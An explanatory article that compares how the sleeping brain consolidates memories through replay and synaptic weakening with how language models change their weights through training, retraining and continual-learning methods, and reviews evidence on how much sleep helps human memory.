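# How memory consolidation during human sleep compares with weight updates in artificial neural networks

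## What changes when a brain or a neural network learns

Memory consolidation makes a new, fragile memory more stable and often changes its form. In people, part of this process happens during sleep. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other modern AI, learn by changing large sets of numbers called weights, and their makers decide when those changes start and stop. For example, a company might collect several months of new text and then train its language model again. Whether such retraining can do for a network what sleep does for a person depends on what changes in each, and when.

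### Synapses and weights

A brain stores much of what it learns in its synapses, the junctions through which one neuron (nerve cell) influences another. Experience changes how strongly synapses pass on signals. The best-known change is long-term potentiation. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic experiment, in which researchers stimulate one neuron and record the electrical response in a neuron it connects to. A later stimulus of the same intensity can produce a markedly larger response, and the increase may last from hours to weeks. The usual explanation is Hebb's rule, under which two neurons that are repeatedly active together become more likely to fire together afterwards.

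A weight is the rough counterpart of a synapse's strength. It is a number that sets how strongly one unit of an artificial network affects another, and a large language model has billions of them. Training usually begins with random weights and improves them by gradient descent. For each weight, a program calculates the gradient, which is how steeply the network's error would rise if that weight went up a little. It then moves the weight the other way:

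new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. With an old weight of 0.50, a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.20, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.48. One such step has almost no effect, but training a language model repeats it for all the weights, over 1 to 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, according to Krishnamurthy (2026) in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*.

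Synaptic changes and weight updates are alike more in role than in mechanism. Hebb's rule adjusts a synapse using only the activity of the two neurons it connects. Gradient descent requires an error measured at the network's output and traced back through every layer, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything equivalent.

### Training and use

In both training and use, a language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In Krishnamurthy's toy example with a three-word vocabulary, the model follows "The dog chased" with "cat" at a probability of 0.659, "ball" at 0.242 and "car" at 0.099. In use, the program draws one of these words at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The weights don't change. In training, the text already contains the next word. If that word is "ball",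 the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, about 1.42, and gradient descent shifts the weights so that "ball" would get a slightly higher probability next time.

A neural network's weights change continually during training, but most developers fix them afterward, so a chatbot's weights usually stay the same from one conversation to the next. Krishnamurthy notes that providers update deployed models centrally, in cycles of weeks to months, rather than after each user's interaction. A provider may save conversations and train a later model on them, but the model in the conversation learns nothing lasting from it.

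The Claude models of the AI company Anthropic are a typical case. Anthropic writes in its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that it is "constantly updating Claude's data", but each model has its own cutoff, such as August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. The specifications in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* list a cutoff of June 2026, a release date of 1 September 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than September 2027. By then, the newest information in that model's weights will be more than a year old. Ten weeks after the release, Anthropic announced an upgrade as a separate model with a new version number, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

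A model with fixed weights receives new information through its context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines as the set of tokens included when the model generates its output. The context window limits the size of that set. Krishnamurthy gives about 100,000 tokens as typical, and Claude Fable 5.1 has room for a million. A user can paste in a report written yesterday and get correct answers about it without changing any weights, but the model loses the report when the session ends. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories and can follow the present moment but form no new lasting memories.

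In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on 20 single-sentence facts, one after another, starting each round from the weights left by the previous one. They then asked it questions without supplying the facts, so anything it had learned from the training had to be in its weights. For comparison, they gave the original model, without this training, each question along with the relevant fact in its prompt, so it did not need to learn the fact.

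Developers have practical reasons for keeping a model's weights fixed. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the training infrastructure, the risk of losing earlier abilities, and the new evaluation and safety checks that every update requires. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies these checks as the main constraint, ahead of computing time. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes outside approval, all of which apply to one exact set of weights and no longer describe the running model once those weights change.

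### Four ways to keep a system current

Developers who want a system to keep up with the world have four arrangements to choose from, and they can combine them.

An online update changes the weights within seconds or minutes, as new data arrive. This is the fastest way to update a model with new information. It leaves little time to test a new version before people use it, and a burst of bad data directly changes the weights, which are the model's long-term memory.

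In periodic retraining, a developer collects new data and then changes the weights in a separate training run, while the old version stays in service. For language models, this can be continued pretraining, in which an existing model is trained further on a large body of new text instead of starting again from random weights. The developer can choose the data, mix in old material, test the result and discard it if it is worse. Until the next run, however, the model's weights do not reflect newer data.

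During an artificial sleep phase, a network takes in no new outside data and changes its weights using its own activity or examples it generates. Behrouz and colleagues propose a learner that alternates between an active phase, in which it receives new data, and a sleep phase, in which it receives little or none and reprocesses what it already holds. Periodic retraining also happens away from users, but it uses examples from outside the network.

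An agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, can also store what it learns in written notes instead of changing its weights. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such a memory system, tested this on 97 simulated customer service tasks for a bank, with four attempts at each. After an attempt, the agent wrote a short rule into a store that it could search later. When the agent also received the correct solution after each failure, Claude Sonnet 5's average success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. The store carried over between attempts at the same task, so much of the gain may come from looking up stored answers. Even with notes and corrections, Mistral Large, the other model they tested, solved only 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without notes.

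Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) uses the term "dreaming" for a process that involves an agent's notes, although the name suggests an artificial sleep phase. According to a Chinese account of the work, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), the company's definition of agent memory excludes changes to weights.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods for continual learning on standard tests rearranged into successive stages. Methods that only rewrote the prompt fitted each new stage quickly but did worse on future tasks. Online reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts and uses the scores to change its weights, adapted best to updated knowledge but was sensitive to errors in the scores.

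### Two stores and a night's sleep

A brain's synapses can keep changing, whereas an artificial neural network's weights are often fixed when it is released. The brain also divides learning between structures that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus, a small curved structure deep in each side of the brain, learns fast and, on the standard account, holds a memory temporarily. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns slowly and keeps knowledge for the long term.

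Feld and Diekelmann (2015) explain in *Sleep smart* how the hippocampus and neocortex work together. A new experience leaves traces in both. The neocortex stores parts of the experience in different areas, such as a face in one and a voice in another, and direct connections between these parts take time to form. Until then, the hippocampus links them. During sleep, it repeatedly reactivates the parts, which strengthens the cortical connections until they can link the parts without the hippocampus.

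Later work has complicated this account. Chen and colleagues report that the hippocampus can stay involved in old memories, and that different kinds of memory seem to take partly separate routes. They also describe a 2017 study of fear memory in mice, in which Kitamura and colleagues found that immature memory cells formed in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the neocortex, during learning and matured afterwards. If this holds more widely, "transfer" is a poor word for consolidation, because the lasting trace forms in the neocortex from the start and then has to develop.

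Consolidation is the second of three memory stages, between encoding, which takes information in, and retrieval, which brings it back to mind. Someone who plays a card-matching game in the evening encodes where the pairs lie, consolidates those locations overnight and retrieves them in the next day's game. Chen and colleagues distinguish synaptic consolidation, which stabilises the connections between individual neurons, from systems consolidation, the slower reorganisation of a memory across brain regions.

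Ordinary network training lacks the brain's intermediate stage between taking in an experience and storing it long term. Each gradient step processes an example and updates the network's weights in one operation. Recalling an old memory can also re-engage the hippocampus and open the memory to revision, whereas answering a question doesn't change a language model with fixed weights.

Sleep has two main kinds, REM and NREM, named for the presence or absence of rapid eye movements. Researchers tell them apart by recording brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone. NREM sleep has three stages of increasing depth, N1 to N3, and N3 is also called slow-wave sleep. REM is the stage most associated with vivid dreams. A sleeper moves through NREM into REM in cycles of 90 to 120 minutes, about five a night according to *The Criticality of Consciousness*. Deep sleep takes up much of the early cycles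 and REM lengthens towards morning, so a person who gets up after four hours has had most of the night's deep sleep but relatively little of its REM.

People learn new facts while awake. Feld and Diekelmann knew of no demonstration that people can learn facts or events while asleep, and the little evidence for any learning during sleep concerned simple conditioning. The sleeping brain therefore mainly processes existing memories, through replay, in which neural activity that occurred during learning happens again.

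### Keeping the old while learning the new

A system that keeps learning needs both plasticity, the ability to learn, and stability, the ability to retain what it has learned. A change that improves one can harm the other. Training an artificial network only on new material can cause catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities, because the same weights store both old and new knowledge.

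When a chatbot loses track of the start of a long conversation, the text has dropped out of its context window but its weights are intact, so the user can paste the text back in. To recover an ability lost through changes to the weights, a developer needs to train the model further or restore a saved copy of the old one.

Krishnamurthy sets out a common compromise, which freezes most of the network and trains a small set of added weights. Training then looks for the values that make this sum as small as possible:

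error on the new text + λ × disturbance to what the network had learned

The developer chooses λ. If λ is zero, the sum contains no penalty for damaging old knowledge. A very large λ keeps the added weights almost fixed, so the network learns almost nothing from the new text. Continual learning means learning from a sequence of new material while keeping earlier knowledge and the ability to learn more, so it requires a workable value between these extremes.

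*Does overnight memory consolidation support next-day learning?* describes the brain's problem as forming new memories without overwriting existing ones. In the standard model, the brain does this with two stores. The hippocampus takes in new information quickly, and the neocortex changes gradually over days and weeks of reactivation. A language model also has a fast store, its context window, and a lasting one, its weights, but nothing passes from the context window to the weights until somebody starts a training run.

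Learning systems differ in how they handle that passage, and five questions bring the differences out:

1. Where does new information go first? It may enter a temporary store, such as the hippocampus, a context window or a file of notes, or it may go directly into the weights.
2. When does the lasting store change: at once, at intervals, or only when a developer decides?
3. What does the system rehearse? Some systems go back over real past examples and some over imitations they have generated. Others see only the new material.
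4. What does it weaken or remove? Some loss is damage, and some makes room for further learning.
5. What does it retain, and what can it generalise? A system can repeat a fact word for word and fail to apply it, or keep the general rule and lose the episode that taught it.

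## How the sleeping brain replays memories and weakens synapses

A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In *Reactivation of hippocampal ensemble memories during sleep*, Wilson and McNaughton (1994) tested whether waking activity returns during sleep. They recorded large groups of place cells in three rats during spatial tasks and during the slow-wave sleep before and after. Cells that had fired together at particular locations during the task fired together more often in the sleep after the task than in the sleep before it. Cells that had been silent during the task, or had fired in separate places, showed no such increase. The effect faded gradually over each sleep session.

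Wilson and McNaughton measured which cells fired together. Later researchers found that place cells also fire again in sequence, usually much faster than during the original run. Girardeau and Lopes-dos-Santos (2021), in *Brain neural patterns and the memory function of sleep*, call repeated joint firing "reactivation" and a repeated sequence "replay". Many writers use "replay" for both, but a brain can reactivate the parts of an experience without repeating their order.

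### From the hippocampus to the neocortex

The leading account of what this repeated firing does is active systems consolidation. The word "active" marks a contrast with an older idea, that sleep helps memory only by shutting out new experiences that would interfere. The account depends on three rhythms of NREM sleep:

- **Slow oscillations** pass through the neocortex about once every one to two seconds (0.5–1 Hz). Neurons across a wide area switch between an UP state, in which many of them fire, and a DOWN state, in which nearly all are silent.
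- **Sleep spindles** are short bursts of waves at 10–15 Hz that swell and then fade. They start in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the neocortex.
- **Sharp-wave ripples** are very brief bursts in the hippocampus, at 100–250 Hz in rodents and around 100 Hz in people. Electrodes on the scalp can't pick them up, so researchers need electrodes inside the brain.

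Consolidation begins while the animal is awake. During an experience, cells in CA3 and CA1, two neighbouring parts of the hippocampus, fire in time with theta waves (5–12 Hz) and form a linked group called an assembly, which holds the new information. In later NREM sleep, CA3 cells spontaneously fire together in a burst and set off a much larger burst in CA1. This event, called a sharp-wave ripple, reactivates the assembly and strengthens the connections within it.

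The memory then has to reach the neocortex, and this depends on timing. *To Replay, Perchance to Consolidate* (Genzel and Robertson, 2015) describes a slow oscillation that starts in the prefrontal cortex and travels to the hippocampus, where a ripple follows. Prefrontal cells respond about 30 to 50 milliseconds after the ripple. If a spindle comes next, a second, larger wave of firing follows in the cortex and may carry the replay to other areas, such as the motor cortex. Many repetitions of this sequence gradually make the memory less dependent on the hippocampus. Chen and colleagues cite recordings from epilepsy patients that show the same nesting of ripples within spindles and spindles within slow oscillations.

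Signals also run from the neocortex to the hippocampus, and they help select which memories the hippocampus reactivates. According to Girardeau and Lopes-dos-Santos, activity in the cortex can predict which memory the hippocampus is about to reactivate, and a sound or smell presented during sleep can bias which one it reactivates.

The best evidence for this account comes from experiments that interfere with the rhythms. In a closed-loop experiment, a computer detects a ripple as it begins and immediately triggers a stimulus that disrupts it. Rats treated this way after learning have severe problems with spatial memory. Because ripples may do more than replay memories, Gridchyn and colleagues ran a more selective experiment, which Girardeau and Lopes-dos-Santos describe. After rats had searched for food in two environments, the researchers disrupted every ripple except those that reactivated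 memories of the first. The rats later did better in the first environment than in the second. Other researchers improved animals' memory by strengthening the coupling between the rhythms, either by triggering a DOWN state and a spindle just after each ripple or by using light to produce spindles in time with the other two rhythms.

However, ripples can occur without replay. Giri, Kaya and colleagues (2023), in *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay*, recorded rats for about 12 hours after they had explored a new maze. Rats kept awake had ripples at least as often as rats that slept, but their reactivation and replay declined. Even in normal sleep, current methods find no recognisable sequence in nearly 80% of ripples. These ripples may contain older memories that the experimenter never recorded, or no memory at all. Girardeau and Lopes-dos-Santos also point out that no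 experiment has separated the effect of the order in which cells fire from the effect of their firing close together in time. The order may therefore contribute nothing to consolidation.

### How mice keep new and old memories apart

The hippocampus reactivates older memories during sleep as well as new ones. If an old and a new memory became active in the same burst, Hebb's rule implies that the brain might link them by mistake or alter the old one. Theorists have suggested that the brain limits this interference by replaying old and new memories in random alternation, much as engineers mix old and new examples when training a network.

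Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay*, tested this idea against another, that each kind of memory has its own periods within sleep. They recorded large groups of hippocampal neurons in mice while tracking the animals' pupils, which is practical because mice sleep with their eyes open (US National Institute of Mental Health, *How the Brain Creates New Memories While Maintaining Old Ones*). The pupils shrank during REM sleep. During NREM sleep they widened and narrowed in a cycle of about a minute, which revealed structure within a state that most rodent researchers had treated as uniform.

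Replay followed this cycle. During ripples that occurred while the pupils were small, the brain mostly replayed recent experiences. It replayed older memories mainly while the pupils were large. The hippocampus also received stronger excitatory input from outside when the pupils were small, and local inhibition was more prominent when they were large.

Two of the researchers, Chang and Tang, describe in *Window to the soul* (2025) how the team tested whether the timing mattered for memory. Mice learned which hole in a "cheeseboard" maze hid a sugar reward and then slept for two hours. A computer tracked their ripples and pupils and disrupted only the ripples in one part of the cycle, using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. Mice that lost their small-pupil ripples could not find the reward afterwards, while those that lost their large-pupil ripples found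 it as well as untreated mice did.

In a second experiment, mice learned one reward location over several days and then a new one. Disrupting the small-pupil ripples damaged their memory of the new location but not of the familiar one, so the treatment is unlikely to have simply confused the mice or made them poor at navigating.

The results favour separate periods over random alternation, at least in this task. Replay can strengthen a new memory's connections during one part of the cycle, and older memories replay half a minute or so later, which should make the two less likely to interfere with each other. This is still an inference, because the researchers disrupted replay but did not test the idea directly by forcing old and new memories to replay together. The experiments also do not establish what the replay of older memories achieves, since disrupting large-pupil ripples had no effect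 on behaviour. The animals were mice, and researchers have not yet shown that people's pupils mark the same division within NREM sleep.

### Recordings from inside the human brain

Surgeons implant electrodes in people's brains only for medical reasons, so direct recordings of human replay come from small groups of patients. Some of the clearest recordings come from BrainGate, a clinical trial in which people with paralysis control a computer cursor through electrodes in the motor cortex, the area that directs movement. A program translates the firing of their neurons into cursor movements, so the researchers know exactly which neural pattern produced each movement and can search for that pattern later.

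Eichenlaub, Jarosiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Replay of Learned Neural Firing Sequences during Rest in Human Motor Cortex*, did this with two participants over ten sessions. In each session the participant moved the cursor to four targets in a given order. One order came up 66 times, mixed in with 22 trials of other orders. Participants completed the repeated order correctly 80% of the time, against 67% for the others. They rested for 20 to 30 minutes both before and after the game, and could nap. The researchers searched both rests for neural patterns that matched the four targets in the practised order. These made up 0.39% of all four-target runs before the game and 0.68% after it. The share that matched the other orders hardly changed.

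These rests were too short for deep sleep. In *Learned Motor Patterns Are Replayed in Human Motor Cortex during Sleep*, Rubin, Hosman and colleagues (2022) recorded a 36-year-old man through whole nights. He played a similar game, in which 120 of the day's 160 trials used the same sequence of four targets. In the second of two sessions, the researchers found 4 matches for that sequence in his neural signals during nine hours of sleep the night before the game, and 85 during ten hours the night after. Scrambling the timing of the later night's signals typically produced about 14 matches by chance. The first session was much less clear, with 66 matches when about 53 were expected by chance. In both sessions, replay at the original speed was more common in slow-wave sleep than the length of that stage would predict.

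The man's accuracy on the practised sequence rose from 64% on the day of the second session to 92% the next day. But he had just practised it 120 times, and the study had no comparison night without sleep. There is better evidence in rats that motor replay improves a skill. Ramanathan, Gulati and Ganguly (2015), in *Sleep-Dependent Reactivation of Ensembles in Motor Cortex Promotes Skill Consolidation*, trained rats on a skilled forelimb movement. After sleep the rats moved faster without losing accuracy, and this gain was linked to replay during NREM sleep. Rats with restricted sleep showed no such gain. In people, *Reactivation of Motor-Related Gamma Activity in Human NREM Sleep* reports that brain patterns from a finger-tapping task returned during sleep in nine epilepsy patients, but this was not associated with changes in their performance.

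Whether replay helps people remember facts and events may depend more on when it happens than on how much of it there is. In *Electrophysiological mechanisms of human memory consolidation*, Zhang, Fell and Axmacher (2018) recorded brain activity in 12 epilepsy patients who viewed a series of images and then rested in the afternoon. The activity specific to each image returned both while the patients were awake and during NREM sleep, and overall it returned just as much for images they later forgot as for images they remembered. The two groups of images differed only in the activity that coincided with ripples in NREM sleep. During these ripples, the brain replayed the later part of its response to remembered images, from 500 to 1,200 milliseconds after the image had appeared, while replay of the first half-second was stronger for forgotten images. The later part of the response was also the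 part related to memory when the patients first viewed the images, so they may have consolidated what they had already processed well.

Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed human recordings so far in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. They recorded 1,415 neurons in 17 epilepsy patients. Some of these neurons were concept cells, which respond to a particular person or object whether the patient sees a picture or reads the name. In the morning, the researchers showed each patient 100 to 150 pictures to find some that made individual neurons fire. They wrote a short illustrated story around those pictures, and the patient learned the story in the evening. The researchers could then follow the neurons that responded to the story's characters and objects through the night.

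The neurons for different parts of the story fired together, particularly during ripples in slow-wave sleep. During these ripples, the average correlation between two concept cells in the hippocampus was 0.18 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match), compared with 0.04 for similar neurons that responded to none of the pictures. Most of the significant time lags between concept cells were under 25 milliseconds, short enough for one cell's firing to change its connection with the other.

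But the neurons did not fire in the order of the story. Of 28 pairs in the hippocampus with a clear firing order during slow-wave sleep, 11 matched the plot and 17 fired in the reverse order, which is no better than chance. Niediek and colleagues suggest that this is because human concept cells work differently from rat place cells. A rat's place cells seem to have a preferred firing order before the animal enters a new maze, and the hippocampus assigns them to successive places along the route. A human concept cell already stands for a particular person or thing, so the brain can't reassign it to suit the order of a new story. The researchers think people must store the order of events in some other way.

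The correlation during ripples came from only 13 pairs of concept cells, which limits what this study can establish. The patients also remembered 94% of the story's items the next morning, so they forgot too little for the study to test whether more reactivation led to better memory.

### Replay while awake

Several of these studies found replay in people who were awake. Eichenlaub and colleagues divided participants' rest periods into probable wakefulness and light sleep, and found replay of the practised sequence in both. They suggest that waking replay may stabilise a memory in the hours before bedtime, and that sleep then builds the longer-term connections across the cortex.

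In an October 2026 preprint, *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, Dash, Claudino and colleagues asked 25 participants to learn a sequence of movements, with short rests between periods of practice. They measured brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Replay tended to occur when the pupils were small, and clustered in the phase when they were narrowing. People with more frequent replay also improved more across the rests during early learning. The link between replay and small pupils agrees with Chang and colleagues' results in mice, where small pupils went with recent memories. However, Dash and colleagues studied waking rest and a newly learned skill, so their results don't show whether the human brain replays old memories at other times.

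If replay also happens during waking rest, sleep must add something else. Genzel and Robertson proposed in 2015 that hippocampal replay may influence the wider cortex only during sleep, when slow oscillations and spindles are present. Eichenlaub and colleagues later found waking replay in the motor cortex, which counts against a strict version of this idea. A weaker version fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found that replay was linked to later memory only when it occurred during ripples in NREM sleep.

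### Why synapses may need to weaken

Waking experience strengthens many synapses, and replay strengthens some of them again. If nothing reversed this, synapses would approach their maximum strength and the brain would lose its capacity to learn. More than two decades ago, Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, neuroscientists at the University of Wisconsin, proposed the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, under which the total strength of the brain's synapses rises during the day and falls during sleep, allowing the brain to keep learning the next day.

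The effect of weakening synapses depends on which ones weaken most. Suppose one synapse belongs to a useful memory and has a strength of 0.8, while another reflects a chance event and has a strength of 0.2. If sleep reduces both by a quarter, to 0.6 and 0.15, their total falls from 1 to 0.75, but the first is still four times as strong as the second. If sleep instead reduces them to 0.7 and 0.05, the total is the same, but the first is now 14 times as strong. Genzel and Robertson quote an earlier formulation by Tononi and Cirelli in which sleep regulates synapses "non-specifically", as in the first case. The Wisconsin group now uses the term "down-selection", which is closer to the second.

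Synapse strength is hard to measure in a living, sleeping animal, so much of the evidence is indirect. One common measure is slow-wave activity, the strength of brain waves between 0.5 and 4 Hz. Large slow waves require many neurons to switch on and off together, and strong connections help them do so. Slow waves are largest after a long time awake and shrink as sleep continues, as the hypothesis predicts. The cortex's response to a standard stimulus follows the same pattern. Researchers have also examined brain tissue directly and found that after sleep, synapses are smaller and there are fewer of the molecules associated with strong synapses.

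*Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions* (Driessen, Squarcio and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which mice learned to run on a complex wheel. Those that slept straight afterwards did better in the next session than those that stayed awake. The improvement accompanied a weakening of synapses that the task had not used.

The main objection to the hypothesis is that some synapses strengthen during sleep. A 2014 study by Yang and colleagues, which Genzel and Robertson cite, found that sleep after learning promoted the growth of new dendritic spines on particular branches of neurons. Dendritic spines are small outgrowths on which many synapses sit. Active systems consolidation also requires connections in the neocortex to strengthen overnight. Firing rates in the hippocampus rise during NREM sleep, although they fall over sleep as a whole.

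Total synaptic strength could still fall during sleep if a few synapses grow while most shrink, but sleep does not weaken all synapses uniformly. Genzel and Robertson describe a "push–pull" arrangement in which replay strengthens the important traces and general weakening reduces the rest. A single ripple may do both. Girardeau and Lopes-dos-Santos report that ripples, long assumed to strengthen synapses, can also weaken them, and that suppressing ripples prevents the normal decline in the brain's responses over a period of sleep. They also consider the possibility that ripples exist mainly to keep synapses in balance and that recent learning biases which cells take part, which would make consolidation a by-product of maintenance.

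### Sleep-like activity in awake mice

If slow waves weaken synapses, producing them in an awake animal should have some of the effects of sleep. Driessen, Cirelli, Tononi and colleagues tested this in mice, in an experiment published in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026. According to their earlier preprint, they kept the mice awake for five hours by giving them new objects. During the last half hour, they used light to silence neurons in one part of the cortex in short, repeated pulses. The neurons fired normally between pulses, so this patch of cortex alternated between activity and silence, as it does in deep sleep, while the mouse stayed awake.

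When the mice slept, the treated side of the brain showed weaker slow waves than the other side for the first hour, as though it had already had some sleep. The alternation was essential to this effect, since the later slow waves did not change in other mice when the researchers reduced firing by about the same amount but held it down steadily.

The team also examined mice that had not slept at all after the treatment. The treated side of the cortex had fewer AMPA receptors of a type that marks strong excitatory synapses, and the reduction was similar in size to that after natural sleep.

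The researchers then tested memory by letting mice explore a box with a uniform floor texture and replacing half of the floor with a new texture 24 hours later. A mouse that remembers the old texture spends more time on the new one. Mice that had gone without sleep for the first hour after learning did worse than mice that had slept. Eight mice that stayed awake for that hour but received the sleep-like pulses on both sides of the brain did as well as the mice that had slept.

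This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlations because the researchers produced the rhythm themselves, without the rest of sleep. It doesn't show that weaker synapses caused the better memory, since the team measured synapses and memory in different animals. They also did not look for replay, which the pulses could have encouraged. Luis de Lecea, a sleep researcher at Stanford who was not involved, said in de Chassey (2026), *Making waves*, that it is unclear whether the method would work in other parts of the cortex. Adrien Peyrache of McGill University added that nobody yet knows whether treating one region can reduce the whole brain's need for sleep.

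### What REM sleep contributes

Most of the evidence above concerns NREM sleep. REM sleep may also matter for memory, but researchers have studied this possibility much less and know little about how it would work.

Replay can occur in REM sleep. Louie and Wilson (2001), in *Temporally structured replay of awake hippocampal ensemble activity*, found that patterns of hippocampal activity covering tens of seconds to minutes of a rat's waking behaviour returned in REM sleep at about their original speed. In NREM sleep, by contrast, replay occurs in compressed bursts. But by 2015, Genzel and Robertson could point to only a few such reports of replay in REM sleep.

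The best evidence that REM sleep contributes to memory consolidation comes from experiments that interfere with it. Theta waves dominate the hippocampus during this stage, and when researchers used light to suppress them in mice, the animals had poorer memory for the context of an event. Altering the activity of newly born hippocampal neurons during REM sleep impaired memory for a frightening place. However, Niediek and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice remembered objects better after researchers silenced a certain group of neurons during REM sleep, which suggests that some REM activity normally promotes forgetting.

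REM sleep may also help adjust synapses. Girardeau and Lopes-dos-Santos cite evidence that it strengthens some dendritic spines in the neocortex and eliminates others. They also report that hippocampal firing rates fall markedly during REM sleep, and that the number of spindles and ripples in the preceding NREM sleep predicts this fall. The two stages may therefore work in sequence, with NREM sleep reactivating memories and REM sleep then restoring balance.

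The evidence no longer fits neatly with an older theory that NREM sleep consolidates memories of facts and events, while REM sleep consolidates emotional memories and skills. After rats had an unpleasant experience in a particular place, the joint activity pattern in the hippocampus and the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, returned during NREM sleep but not during REM sleep. The motor replay that Rubin and colleagues recorded was also most frequent in slow-wave sleep.

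There is very little direct evidence either way in people. Only 5 of the 12 patients Zhang and colleagues recorded reached REM sleep during their nap, which was too few to analyse. Niediek and colleagues recorded whole nights and found that 21 of 29 concept cells in the hippocampus fired less in REM sleep than in waking, while 3 fired more.

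## How much sleep helps people remember

For about a century, psychologists have used one basic experiment to test whether sleep helps people remember. Participants learn something, such as a list of words, then either sleep or stay awake for the same length of time, and then take a memory test.

Berres (2023), in *The Sleep Benefit in Episodic Memory*, traces the idea that sleep helps memory to Hermann Ebbinghaus. In 1885, he noticed that memory after about nine hours, and after a day, was better than his formula for forgetting predicted, but he attributed this to error. In 1924, Jenkins and Dallenbach had two people learn nonsense syllables and recall them 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours later. They remembered more after sleep than after the same time awake.

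### Why a fair comparison is difficult

In a common version of the experiment, one group learns at 9 p.m., sleeps, and takes the test at 9 a.m. The other group learns at 9 a.m. and takes the test at 9 p.m. Both groups wait 12 hours, but besides sleep, they also differ in the time of day when they learn and take the test.

One difference is the time of day, since the sleepers learn in the evening and take the test in the morning, while the others do the reverse. Suppose people learn two more words in the evening than in the morning, and can recall two more in the morning than in the evening. The sleepers would then score four words higher even if sleep did nothing. Researchers often add control groups that learn and take the test within a single morning or evening, but these would not reveal the problem in this example, because each group would have one of the two advantages and their scores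 would be equal.

Berres describes an experiment by Erdfelder and colleagues that estimated learning, storage and retrieval separately. They randomly assigned 40 people to learn word pairs at 9 a.m. or 9 p.m. and tested them after six minutes or 12 hours. They found no sign that people learned better in the evening or retrieved better in the morning, although with about ten people per group they could easily have missed a small effect.

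Researchers can avoid the time-of-day problem by keeping one group awake all night, but sleep loss causes lapses of attention, which could lower that group's test scores even if their memories are intact. Letting people catch up on sleep before the test should reduce this effect. However, Crowley, Alderman and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic and meta-analytic review of the impact of sleep restriction*, report that catch-up sleep may not remove the deficit, which suggests that tiredness during the test only partly explains it.

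Interference is harder to deal with. Someone who stays awake keeps talking, reading and learning, any of which may disrupt an earlier memory, while a sleeper takes in almost nothing. Researchers disagree about whether this difference is a flaw in the experiment or the reason sleep helps.

### The size of the benefit

In a meta-analysis, Berres and Erdfelder combined 823 effects of sleep on episodic memory, which is memory for particular events and their context. The effects came from 177 articles published between 1967 and 2019. The average benefit of sleep was 0.44, measured as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

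This average may be too high, because studies that find a benefit are more likely to be published. One statistical correction for selective reporting lowered it to 0.28. Another method, applied to 20 subsets of the data, gave a median of 0.41, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

If people who stay awake recall 20 words on average, with a standard deviation of 5, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations would mean that people who sleep recall 1.4 more words on average. If you picked one sleeper and one non-sleeper at random, the sleeper would have the better score about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if sleep made no difference. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 cm, so an equivalent difference in average height between two groups of men would be 2 cm, which you probably wouldn't notice by looking at them.

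That is still a respectable effect for memory research. Berres compares the uncorrected 0.44 with the benefit of taking a test on material instead of studying it again, which another meta-analysis estimated at 0.50.

Crowley and colleagues combined 125 effects from 1,234 participants and found that nights of 3 to 6.5 hours impaired memory by g = 0.29 compared with nights of 7 to 11 hours. They found no evidence of publication bias. But this figure includes short nights before learning as well as after it, so it does not measure consolidation alone.

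A meta-analysis by Newbury and colleagues found that missing a whole night's sleep before learning impaired memory more (an effect size of 0.62) than missing it afterwards (0.28). Part of the larger effect may reflect how hard it is to concentrate after a night without sleep. The larger effect also fits the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which holds that sleep restores the brain's capacity to learn.

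Crowley and colleagues found no significant difference overall between the effects of partial and total sleep loss on memory. For sleep after learning, however, losing the whole night impaired memory more than losing part of it. Losing slow-wave sleep was also more harmful than losing other stages. A four-hour night includes most of a night's slow-wave sleep, so it may still provide much of the benefit for consolidation.

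### Cueing memories during sleep

Comparing different memories in the same sleeper avoids many of these problems. In targeted memory reactivation, people learn material along with sounds or smells, and researchers present some of these cues again while they sleep. *Reactivating memory, replicating science* (Beitner and Feld, 2026) describes the best-known example, a 2009 experiment by Rudoy and colleagues. Participants learned the locations of images, each linked to a sound, and then heard some of the sounds during slow-wave sleep. They forgot less about the locations of the images whose sounds had been played. Tiredness and time of day can't explain the difference, because each participant's cued and uncued memories went through the same period of sleep.

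In 2020, Hu and colleagues pooled 212 effects from experiments of this kind and found an average benefit of g = 0.29. Cueing helped during NREM sleep but not during REM sleep or while people were awake. This figure is close to the corrected estimate for sleep itself, but it measures how much a cue adds for someone who is already asleep.

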